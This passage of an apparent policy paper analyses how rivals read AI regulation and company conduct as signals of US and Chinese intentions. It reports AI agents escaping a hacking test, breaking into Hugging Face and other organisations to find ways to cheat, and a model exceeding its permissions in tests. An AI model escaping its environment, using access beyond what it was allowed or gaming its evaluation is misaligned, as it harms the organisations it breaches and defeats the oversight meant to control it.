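South Korea is a weaker precedent for rivals than the Soviet Union. Park wanted American aid and knew that Washington would give it only to an anti-Communist government, so his choice was not very independent. A leader who was secretly Communist might also have arrested a few Communists to get the aid. The paper also defines a "security-seeking" South Korea as an anti-Communist one, which concerns loyalty to an alliance rather than restraint towards an enemy.

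### What a law would have to cost

An AI law can separate the two types if the expansionist dislikes it enough. Suppose B's trust in A and A's trust in B are both 0.2. As before, mutual trust is worth 1 to a security-seeking A and 1.5 to an expansionist A, but either type gets this payoff only if B is security-seeking. Winning B's trust is therefore worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to a security-seeking A and 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 to an expansionist A. If passing the law lowers a security-seeking A's payoff by less than 0.2 and an expansionist A's by more than 0.3, only the security-seeking A will pass it.

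These costs are net of the law's domestic benefits. Suppose a strict licensing law slows A's AI industry at a cost of 0.35. If A is security-seeking and fears an AI catastrophe, the lower chance of accidents is worth 0.25 to it, so its net cost is 0.10 and it passes the law. If A is expansionist and thinks AI is safe, it sees no such benefit, so it faces the full cost of 0.35 and refuses.

The separation depends on how much the expansionist fears a catastrophe and whether the law exempts military projects, so a rival has to check both. If the expansionist fears a catastrophe as much as the security-seeking state does, its net cost is also 0.10 and it passes the law too. It will also pass the law if such an exemption reduces its cost to, say, 0.15. So a rival may learn from the law what a government believes about AI without learning what that government wants from the rival.

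### Fear of catastrophe and the wish to dominate

Whether sincere fear of AI makes a government more peaceful depends on whether the route to dominance is itself dangerous.

An expansionist state with e = 1.5 might be able to exploit its rival's restraint only by rushing, with a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that it values at −1. Its expected payoff from exploitation would be 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gets from mutual caution, so it would act as a security-seeking state on that proposal. But if its rival's restraint let it proceed slowly, with only a 5 per cent chance of disaster, exploitation would be worth about 1.38. It would then remain expansionist, even though it feared disaster just as much. This second case is more likely for a state that has a long lead or whose rival has agreed to stop.

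Strict domestic rules are therefore compatible with an ambition to dominate, and may even serve it, since a state that plans to base its power on AI needs AI that obeys it. How much such rules should raise a rival's trust depends on how often fear of catastrophe and ambition occur together. Suppose that 80 per cent of governments that fear a catastrophe would pass a strict law, and 20 per cent of the rest would. If B initially puts the probability that A is afraid at 0.5, the law raises it to 0.8. But if fear is as common among expansionists as among security-seeking states, the law does not change B's trust, meaning its estimate that A is security-seeking. If 70 per cent of security-seeking states and 40 per cent of expansionists are afraid, the likelihood ratio is about 1.4, and trust that starts at 0.2 rises to only 0.26.

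Evidence of fear is still useful, because a government that fears AI sees more to gain from mutual restraint. Suppose A's trust in B, meaning the probability it assigns to B being security-seeking, is 0.9, but A thinks a security-seeking B will cooperate only if it takes the danger of AI seriously. If A thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it does, A expects B to cooperate with probability 0.45, far below the 2/3 that A needs before it will cooperate. If a new law in B raises A's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability of cooperation rises to 0.72 and A can cooperate. Domestic rules are therefore most useful between governments that doubt each other's understanding of AI more than each other's aims.

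### China's rules

China has some of the world's most detailed binding rules on generative AI, but most of them concern content and social order. Measures in force since August 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with regulators. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 measures exclude models that a company or laboratory develops without offering them to the public, and a rival's worst fears about military research would concern such models.

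The Communist Party would want such rules even if it thought advanced AI was perfectly safe, because a chatbot can criticise its leaders or help people organise a protest. Regime security explains these rules so well that they provide almost no evidence of concern about catastrophe. Consumer protection explains some of the other rules, such as duties to protect personal data.

The content rules do help with a different doubt, whether Beijing can control its firms. In 2023 Baidu and other companies had to wait for government approval before opening their chatbots to the public. A government that can delay a commercial launch over political content could probably also delay one over biological weapons risks, though stopping a training run inside a laboratory would be harder.

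China's rules on catastrophic risk are less strict than its content rules. Neither the AI Safety Governance Framework nor the companies' safety commitments are binding, and the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but does not limit what developers may build. Beijing has accepted commercial delays to maintain political control but has not yet imposed comparable delays to prevent a catastrophe. This fits Kyle Chan's view that Chinese companies consider uncontrollable self-improvement a distant prospect. A government that agreed with them could lack strict rules on catastrophic risk and still have peaceful intentions.

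### American federal and state rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the clearest federal statement of concern about frontier AI. It required developers to report very large training runs and give the government the results of their safety tests. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) notes that CSET analyst Owen Daniels discussed the order that December in an article on the need for clear signals in AI policy. But a president can revoke an executive order at any time, and President Trump rescinded this one on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

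The rescission of Biden's order is a simple case of the type-shift problem. A Chinese official who had taken the order as evidence about Biden's officials could have been right about them but wrong about the next administration. The rescission is good evidence that the new administration worried less about catastrophe, or more about the burden on industry, but only weak evidence that it wanted to dominate China.

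Later federal rules have been harder for a rival to assess. An executive order in mid-2026 told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. In August the White House met leading AI companies to clarify how the government would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. There may be good security reasons for keeping the hacking tests secret, but a secret rule, however strict, cannot reassure Beijing unless Washington shows it to Chinese officials privately.

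State legislatures have gone further in public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act requires large developers to publish their plans for managing such risks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires incident reports, and Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law.

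California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold of 50 casualties, which ordinary consumer protection does not explain well. The law is therefore decent evidence that its sponsors fear a catastrophe, but its cost is low. The maximum penalty is a million dollars per violation, and the main duties apply to companies with revenue above 500 million dollars, so a single fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Industry lobbying partly explains the low cost. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stronger bill that many technology companies opposed. The sponsors may therefore be more worried than the law suggests.

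US states do not command the armed forces or negotiate with Beijing, whatever their intentions. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A Chinese analyst trying to understand the federal government's views should give that order more weight than the state laws it targeted.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, including unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

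The accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, though the signatories promise to meet regularly to develop standards. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it "morally binding". Amazon's founder, the heads of Microsoft and executives of Palantir, which supplies software to the Pentagon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

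The accord requires almost no sacrifice from the US government, so signing it does little to show sincere concern. An expansionist administration could sign it without slowing any project, and one that cared only about its technology companies would prefer it to a law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets it as industry self-regulation in response to an alarming series of safety failures. Given that background, the accord is slight evidence against sincere concern, because a government that feared a catastrophe would quite probably have wanted binding rules after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

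It could still lead to something stronger. The text leaves room for future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks, by contrast, welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. If Congress made the audits a legal requirement, the vote would give a rival much better evidence of sincere concern than the ceremony did.

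The next table puts rough, illustrative percentages on these judgements. It assumes that a rival initially sees a 50% chance that the people who made the rule fear an AI catastrophe.

| Choice | Chance if they fear a catastrophe | Chance if they do not | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's content rules | 95% | 95% | 0.50 |
| China's safety framework | 90% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Biden's executive order | 60% | 20% | 0.75 |
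| Trump's rescission of it | 10% | 70% | 0.13 |
| California's frontier law | 70% | 20% | 0.78 |
| White House accord | 40% | 70% | 0.36 |

None of these estimates is a level of trust. Each concerns belief in the danger, held by the particular officials or legislators who acted.

### A law that would reveal more

A government's AI regulation would show something about its aims only if it covered the government's own use of AI as well as its companies'. For example, a law might forbid anyone, including the armed forces, to train a model above a certain size without an independent regulator's approval. An expansionist state would then lose the option it would most want to keep, a secret military project. A security-seeking state would also lose some of this freedom, so the law would be less independent than a rule for chatbots. Extending a law from companies to the military therefore increases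 correlation but reduces independence.

Leaders pass Bowen's test only if they put their own position at risk, which here would mean giving up some control over domestic politics. China's content rules strengthen the party, and the White House accord leaves the president's powers untouched, so neither passes. Creating a regulator that could refuse the president or the Politburo would pass, so neither government is likely to do it soon. A smaller version might be feasible in the United States, where Congress could require reports on military AI projects to a committee that the opposition party helps run.

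### How each side reads the other's rules

American analysts often treat China's AI rules as a guide to what the party fears for itself. This is a fair reading of the content rules, and it fits Chan's account of what worries Chinese policymakers. But it could lead Americans to dismiss a real safety measure because the same regulator also enforces censorship. Washington learned something true from the conduct of Park's government, even though that government was repressive.

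On the Chinese side, Liu Chong's call for American companies to disclose more may mean that he does not think Beijing can learn enough from American rules. A Chinese reader of the White House accord would also have noticed that Trump vowed, the day it was signed, not to "stifle" the technology. Together, the accord and the vow look more like a plan to speed up AI development than a sign of worry.

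American officials can weaken the signal sent by a domestic AI rule by how they describe it. CSET warns that presenting AI policy as an expression of democratic values may strain relations with partners who do not share those values, and may expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. If a safety rule's sponsors call it democratic, Beijing may take it as criticism of the Chinese system. The rule would be more credible if its sponsors explained which accident it is meant to prevent, since Chinese officials have reason to fear that accident too.

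## Reading a state's intentions when private firms build the AI

Governments regulate AI companies and buy from them, but they seldom decide when a company trains or releases a model. When a company delays, publishes or loses control of a model, a rival government therefore faces the attribution problem of judging whether this reflects state policy, the company's commercial interests or its founders' views.

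Often all three explanations fit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", and he may believe it. But the restrictions are also existing American policy, and they hold back Chinese companies whose models often cost less to use than American ones. An analyst in Beijing can't tell from his words which explanation matters most.

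### Diluting a signal

Suppose a security-seeking government would order a long delay to a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time, and an expansionist one 10 per cent of the time. The order has a likelihood ratio of 8. Now suppose the rival sees the delay but does not know who decided on it. The government makes only a quarter of such decisions. Companies make the rest for their own reasons, and they choose to delay half the time whatever the government wants. The chance of a delay is then

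under a security-seeking government: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575

under an expansionist government: 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4

The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.4. If trust starts at 0.2, the delay raises it to only 0.26. Trust would rise to 0.67 if the government had visibly ordered the delay.

The table shows how the ratio changes with the government's share of the decisions and with how often companies do the same thing unprompted.

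| Share of decisions the government makes | Companies delay half the time | Companies delay one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 8 |
| Three quarters | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Half | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| A quarter | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| A tenth | 1.2 | 2.3 |

An act that companies almost never choose on their own is still fairly informative about a state's intentions, even if the government makes few of the decisions. Companies often postpone a product by a few weeks, but they would hardly ever invite a foreign government's inspectors into a data centre. A state that wants credit for restraint should choose an act with no obvious commercial explanation, or prove that it gave the order.

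Dilution also limits how much trust a state should lose over what its companies do. With the chances reversed, an expansionist government would order some hostile act 80 per cent of the time and a security-seeking one 10 per cent. The rival's trust should then fall from 0.5 to 0.11 if it knows that the government was responsible, but only to 0.41 if the government makes a quarter of such decisions.

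### What Chinese officers saw in AlphaGo

Chinese military researchers have already treated a company's achievement as a measure of American power. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Alphabet's London-based company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) held high-level seminars on the match, according to *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017).

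Xiao's doctoral thesis, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, uses more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to measure how the PLA responded to the release of DeepMind's AlphaGo. It applies synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining cases the event did not affect. Xiao finds that the PLA published significantly more on military AI after the release, and that it took DeepMind's capabilities as a signal of American AI power.

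The inference about power was reasonable. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that the US government can buy strategic capabilities from independent companies and may develop closer ties with them. It adds that rivals may believe in close ties that don't exist, which would alarm them just as much.

AlphaGo was not evidence that the United States wanted dominance. The strategists in Kania's account were mostly interested in how AI might help commanders make decisions. A rival can infer from a company's abilities what a state could soon do, but not what it wants. Alarm about those abilities can still set off a race without any loss of trust, because a state that thinks it is far behind may have more to lose by holding back alone.

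Americans could misread the Chinese company DeepSeek in the same way. PLA experts hope to use its models throughout the army's command and surveillance systems, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. This is good evidence of what the PLA wants but poor evidence of why DeepSeek published the models, since an army can download any public model.

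### Finding out who decided

Procurement records are a good place to start, because armies have to describe what they want to buy. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found that it wanted AI for decision support, sensors, data fusion and much else. The Pentagon has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The Intercept quotes contracts under which frontier AI companies are to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

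Someone judging a state's intentions should check whether a contract pays a company to develop a new ability or only to supply an existing product. A government chooses an ability when it commissions a model for tracking submarines, but not when it buys chatbot licences for its clerks.

Even a sensitive contract does not give a government control of the company. Yao and Li (2026), in *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation*, report that Anthropic's Claude became the first commercial language model on classified American military networks in 2025. By the following February, Anthropic and the administration were openly disputing who should set the guardrails. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Washington had previously kept for foreign adversaries such as Huawei.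 A Chinese analyst who had treated Anthropic as an arm of the Pentagon would have had to revise that view within months.

The appraiser should then ask what the government can legally compel a company to do, and how often it has used that power. The answers can change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership sees China's technological and economic position. An estimate of how many decisions Beijing makes for its companies may therefore be out of date after a year or two.

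Personnel are harder to track but worth tracking, because a government probably influences more of a laboratory's decisions if military officers work there or its researchers need security clearances.

Finally, a government may endorse or contradict what a company says. CSET notes that compatible messages from public and private leaders can make commitments on AI more credible. A contradiction shows that the company's position is not the state's.

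### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An export order gave rivals unusually clear evidence of Washington's power over its companies. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern, but the company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed with the order but switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

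The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

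The order was strong evidence that Washington could make its companies obey, at least on who may use a finished model. It did not test whether the government could stop a training run.

The order showed much less about intentions. Security-seeking and expansionist governments would both want to keep a hacking tool away from foreign criminals and spies, though an expansionist one would also want to reserve it for itself. The order restricted only foreigners, so American officials could still use the models. Lutnick's phrase would not have reassured Beijing either. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* quotes a Chinese academic, Gao Lingyun, who says that "national security" has become a political tool for making companies serve Washington's interests.

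A company can also influence the state. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports critics' claim that Anthropic's frequent warnings about AI helped trigger the order. If they are right, the founders' views partly caused the state's policy, and an analyst who tries to separate the two will get the wrong answer.

The order gave rivals more reason to blame the United States for what its companies release, because a government that can block a release bears some responsibility for allowing it. But the government earns no extra credit when a company stops work, because companies don't need permission to stop.

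### Company pauses and pledges

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press reported a wider pause in September. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' networks, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

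These pauses probably cost a lot, since expensive chips either stood idle or did less valuable work. They are decent evidence that the companies were worried about losing control of their models. But companies have to worry about lawsuits and customers under any government, and an expansionist government would also want AI agents to be obedient before relying on them. The pauses were therefore about equally likely whether or not the US government is expansionist (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so they are very weak evidence of its intentions.

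The president's reaction was more informative. On 14 September Donald Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. After that, it was not reasonable to read OpenAI's later pause as a quiet act of state policy. His words are some evidence that he did not favor restraint, although fear of China would explain them just as well as a wish to dominate it would. But the administration apparently let the companies stop, which a government determined to win whatever the consequences might not have done.

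OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in tests the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do. A rival should ask who can still use it, because OpenAI could keep an unreleased model for its own research or supply it to the government, and foreign testers could not examine it. A suspicious government might worry more about such a model than about one on public sale. OpenAI could ease that worry by letting an outside auditor confirm that nobody was using the model.

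Company promises may not last long either. Anthropic used to pledge that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped the pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's choice now depends on what others do, which makes it much less independent in the sense used for domestic laws. A stag hunter who fears that others will defect behaves the same way, so the change is poor evidence of aggression. But a foreign government that had relied on the pledge would have lost its assurance even though neither Anthropic nor Washington had changed leaders.

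### Calling for a slowdown and for chip controls

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing AI development and said this would require cooperation with China. He also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, act against smugglers, and restrict China's remote use of foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

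Suppose Amodei spoke for his government. A slowdown alone would probably shrink the American lead, but adding chip controls might preserve it. Suppose also that a security-seeking government would back either version half the time, while an expansionist one would back the slowdown alone 10 per cent of the time and the combination 40 per cent. Adding the controls would then lower the likelihood ratio in favour of a security-seeking government from 5 to 1.25. Because Amodei in fact runs a company, and the president rejected his advice two days later, his proposal is almost no evidence of the government's intentions.

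There is a reasonable case for combining chip controls with a pause, because the controls would make it harder for China to overtake the United States during the pause. That protection makes restraint safer for Washington but also less convincing to Beijing. A better proposal would commit Washington to relax the controls in stages as China accepted verified limits. An expansionist government would be reluctant to make that offer because it would give up the lead it wanted to keep.

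### Chinese commitments and open models

The voluntary safety commitments of 17 Chinese companies are more closely tied to their government than American companies' commitments are, since Beijing has more say over its companies than Washington does. But they require little sacrifice. A company that wants to please its regulator and its foreign customers would sign them whatever the government's aims, so they would reveal little about those aims even if the Communist Party had written them.

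A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so a government that planned to surprise its rival with a new ability would want to stop an open-weight release. Xi Jinping has also presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, so analysts can attribute the general practice of open release, though not each release, to the state with some confidence.

But openness suits a country that is behind. It wins customers for Chinese companies and reduces what American ones can charge, and the PLA can still train private versions on its own data. Openness also counts slightly against the idea that Beijing fears misuse. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, lack the guardrails that block the use of their American rivals for cybersecurity work. Openness would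 be better evidence of Beijing's intentions if a Chinese company took a clear lead. If Beijing then let that company keep publishing its best model, China would be giving up something an expansionist government would badly want to keep.

### When a company's agents look like a state's hackers

OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to a test of hacking ability. In July, they escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would help them cheat. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face announced the intrusion a week before it said OpenAI was responsible.

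OpenAI agents had also taken over a German programmers' website in May and June and posted more than 10,000 messages to one another there. In September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations, including governments, about its agents' activities. 华侨网's *OpenAI承认其智能体入侵了多家合作伙伴，包括政府、大学和公共机构* (2026) reports that one agent had obtained non-public files from an Australian public health website.

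Investigators would also expect a state's hackers to use stolen passwords, unknown flaws and many machines working together. If the victim had been a Chinese electricity company, it might have known for a week only that a very capable intruder was in its network. After tracing the attack to OpenAI, it would have found that the Pentagon was a customer. The agents on the German site called each other names such as "OpenAI researcher", but a real spy could have used those names too. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the main US cyber agencies did not immediately comment, and a foreign victim could have misread their silence.

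Chinese officials did not treat these intrusions as American state attacks. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* reports that the Ministry of State Security blamed the agents and the slow disclosure. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* says the science ministry's newspaper noted that no human had directly ordered the attack on Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the best-known victims were American, German and Australian, so Beijing had little reason to suspect an operation against China.

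A list of all the victims could help a government clear itself. Suppose Chinese investigators start with a 20 per cent estimate that an intrusion from an American company's computers is a state operation rather than the work of AI agents that escaped the company's control. They then find that it hit a Chinese electricity company. If they think 90 per cent of state operations but only 10 per cent of escapes would hit such a target, their estimate rises to 69 per cent. Washington then shows that the same agents also entered the networks of American agencies and allied hospitals. If the investigators think 10 per cent of state operations would attack such places as cover, while 90 per cent of escapes would enter them, the estimate falls back to 20 per cent. For this to work, the investigators must be able to confirm the list with the other victims.

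Besides sending a prompt warning, a government could order the company to preserve its logs and give them to investigators whom neither state controls. There is a precedent in the Hugging Face case, where two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation, and they and OpenAI all issued Chinese translations. A false account would have been hard to sustain because it would have had to match the victim's own records.

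The government could also forbid its intelligence agencies to use anything the agents had taken, but a rival would struggle to check this. A public penalty for the company would be easier to observe. The June order shows that Washington can act against a model within a day when it worries about foreign users. Washington does not appear to have issued a similar order against OpenAI after July, so Beijing could conclude that it takes foreign use of a model more seriously than what the agents did.

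Before any incident, a government can keep its military hackers off the networks that companies use for testing. If the hackers and the companies used the same machines, a victim would not believe that an intrusion was accidental, whatever the logs showed.

Proof that an attack was accidental may not satisfy the victim. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that security experts forgive errors by AI-directed systems less readily than human errors, and may want to punish a rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. That research concerned weapons and may not apply to hacking. But Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, makes a similar complaint about the Hugging Face attack, because people decided to switch off specific safeguards.

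The excuse also becomes less believable with repeated use. If rivals always accepted that an intrusion was a company's mistake, an expansionist state would soon disguise its operations as mistakes. A government that wants others to believe its explanations has to make real escapes rare.

### Do independent firms make restraint more believable?

Some analysts think private development hides a state's intentions, because an expansionist government does not have to order a race if its companies will race for profit, and it can deny responsibility if something goes wrong. A commentary from SMU, a university in Singapore, goes further and calls frontier AI inseparable from state power. Beijing has also complained about the uncertainty. In August, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said Washington must prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and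 audit rules before substantive talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

The opposite view is that independent companies can refuse a government's orders or expose them. Anthropic publicly described the June order and its own objections on the day the order arrived. If a state laboratory had received the same order, foreigners might never have heard of it. A government that restrains powerful private companies also takes a political risk at home, and Bowen found that such a risk makes a signal easier to believe.

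Refusals are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because an expansionist government needs only one willing company. If three companies could each build a secret weapon and each had a 70 per cent chance of refusing, there would be about a 66 per cent chance that at least one would agree. The companies that refused might warn the world, but the law could forbid them to speak, and Hegseth's threat shows that refusing the government can be expensive. Companies may also become less independent as AI becomes more valuable to the state, which is when a rival would most need them to be independent.

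Private ownership makes a company's restraint weak evidence of what the state wants. It also makes a government's decision to restrain its companies stronger evidence, because the companies will complain publicly and the decision will hurt the government politically. So a government that wants a rival to notice a company's pause should adopt the pause as its own policy. If Washington had forbidden OpenAI to resume training until an independent auditor approved its safeguards, Beijing could have judged the US government's intentions from that decision and from any later reversal of it.

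## How rivals actually read reassuring gestures

A government can order its companies to stop, and its rival can see the order, but the government cannot control how the rival interprets it. The models used so far assume that the rival estimates how likely each type of government would be to make such a gesture, then adjusts its trust accordingly. Political scientists have tested this assumption on students, members of the public and a few hundred officials. People's trust mostly changes in the predicted direction, but often by less than the models imply, and it may hardly change among those who most need reassuring.

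### Students playing for money

Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's two-round game in a laboratory at Purdue University. In each game, a computer paired two players and privately told each one their own type, security-seeking or expansionist. Both also knew the chance that their partner was security-seeking, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The table gives a player's own payoff in the second round.

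| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Security-seeking player cooperates** | $1.00 | $0 |
| **Security-seeking player defects** | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| **Expansionist player cooperates** | $0.67 | $0 |
| **Expansionist player defects** | $1.00 | $0.33 |

For a security-seeking player, these payoffs make k and e both 0.5, so the trust threshold is 0.5. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2. Players then guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and said how sure they were. The experiment produced 8,046 observations.

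The results matched the predictions of Kydd's model. Pairs of security-seeking players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate. As the first-round stakes rose from their lowest level, expansionists stopped cooperating sooner than security-seeking players did. Seeing a cooperative move also increased players' trust more when the stakes had been higher.

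Cooperation was far below the prediction, even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen numbers that favoured it. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, security-seeking pairs should always have cooperated in the second round. Across all trust levels, the highest cooperation rate for any size of first round was just over 40 per cent. When the chance of a security-seeking partner was two in three, the highest rate was 54 per cent.

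These figures make people look more hostile than they were, because a pair cooperates only if both players do. If the two players' choices were independent, a 54 per cent rate for pairs would mean that about 73 per cent of individuals cooperated. A wary minority can therefore prevent cooperation in nearly half of pairs, even when both players want the same thing.

Some of this wariness was a mistake. In some conditions of Yoder and Haynes's experiment, security-seeking players would have done better to cooperate in the first round, given how the other participants actually played, but they still defected 43 per cent of the time. In one high-trust condition, defecting at once earned an average of $0.65, while cooperating earned $0.91. Defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for cooperators. A dislike of risk could explain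 why they defected but not why they guessed badly. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people are disposed to assume the worst, and that offensive realists mistake this disposition for the rational response to anarchy.

### The people who need reassurance least

Unlike players in laboratory games, Americans had decades of history with their rival when Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with Americans about that agreement. The people most likely to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so the costly signal pushed opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, in which people accept information that fits their general outlook and look for reasons to dismiss the rest. Albuyeh and Paradis (2018), in *Thawing Rivalries and Fading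 Friendships*, likewise found that political belief systems strongly affect how people perceive other countries' intentions.

Suppose two ministers in State B assess the same concession by State A. The first has trust of 0.6 and thinks a security-seeking state is three times as likely as an expansionist one to make the concession, so her trust rises to 0.82. The second has trust of 0.2 and thinks a security-seeking state is only 1.1 times as likely to make it, so his trust rises to 0.22. Average trust rises from 0.4 to 0.52, which would look like a success in an opinion poll. But if B cooperates only when both ministers' trust reaches 2/3, the concession doesn't lead to cooperation, because the second minister's trust is still too low.

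The sceptical minister can be rational in treating the concession as weak evidence, since he may believe that expansionist governments are good at imitating peaceful ones. To help distinguish this belief from motivated reasoning, he can write down beforehand how likely an expansionist would be to make the concession. If his estimate rises from 10 per cent before the concession to 80 per cent afterwards, though he has learned nothing new about A's circumstances, he is changing it to protect his conclusion.

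Reassurance would also be less effective if people had a negativity bias, giving bad news about a rival more weight than equally informative good news. Suppose B's trust is 0.4, and A makes a conciliatory move with a likelihood ratio of 4, then a hostile one with a ratio of 1/4. The two should cancel out. But if B treats the good move's ratio as only 2 and counts the bad move fully, trust falls to 0.25, and a second identical pair of moves lowers it to 0.14. A rival with this bias would steadily lose trust in a state that mixes concessions with hostile acts, as most great powers do.

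This bias is hard to measure because the good and bad news have to be equally informative. *Can Rising Powers Reassure?* (Powers and Strange, 2023) illustrates the difficulty. In 2021, Powers and Strange asked 813 people at American think tanks and advocacy groups, and 551 members of the public, about an unnamed, undemocratic country that would be much more powerful in 25 years. Some participants read that its foreign aid followed international best practice, and the rest read that it enriched foreign elites. They also read that the country's leaders were either satisfied or dissatisfied with their influence in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

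Good conduct on aid generally lowered the perceived threat more than statements of satisfaction did, and the statements helped most when they accompanied good conduct. Experts and the public responded alike. But every participant read about either good or bad conduct, never a neutral version, so the difference may show that good conduct reassured people, that bad conduct alarmed them, or both. The large effect of aid policy is also a little surprising, since Yoder's account of rising powers implies that a model aid programme should earn little credit.

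### American officials and Chinese signals

The best evidence on officials comes from Lin and Ralston's *The Elusive Consensus* (2026). In December 2022 they surveyed 255 people who had worked at assistant-director level or above under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump, along with 231 think-tank researchers, 789 academics and 1,931 members of the public. Participants used a 0-to-6 scale to rate the threat from China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad.

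Before giving a rating, everyone read that China's foreign minister had called concerns about the programme overstated. One group read nothing more. The others also read one of three reasons, which had the following main effects.

| The minister's reason | Who changed their rating | Change in perceived threat |
|---|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African debts | Think-tank researchers | −0.50 |
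| Everyone gains, including the United States if it joins | Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts | About −0.53 |
| The United States invests in Africa too, so criticism is hypocritical | Policymakers and the public | About +0.23 |

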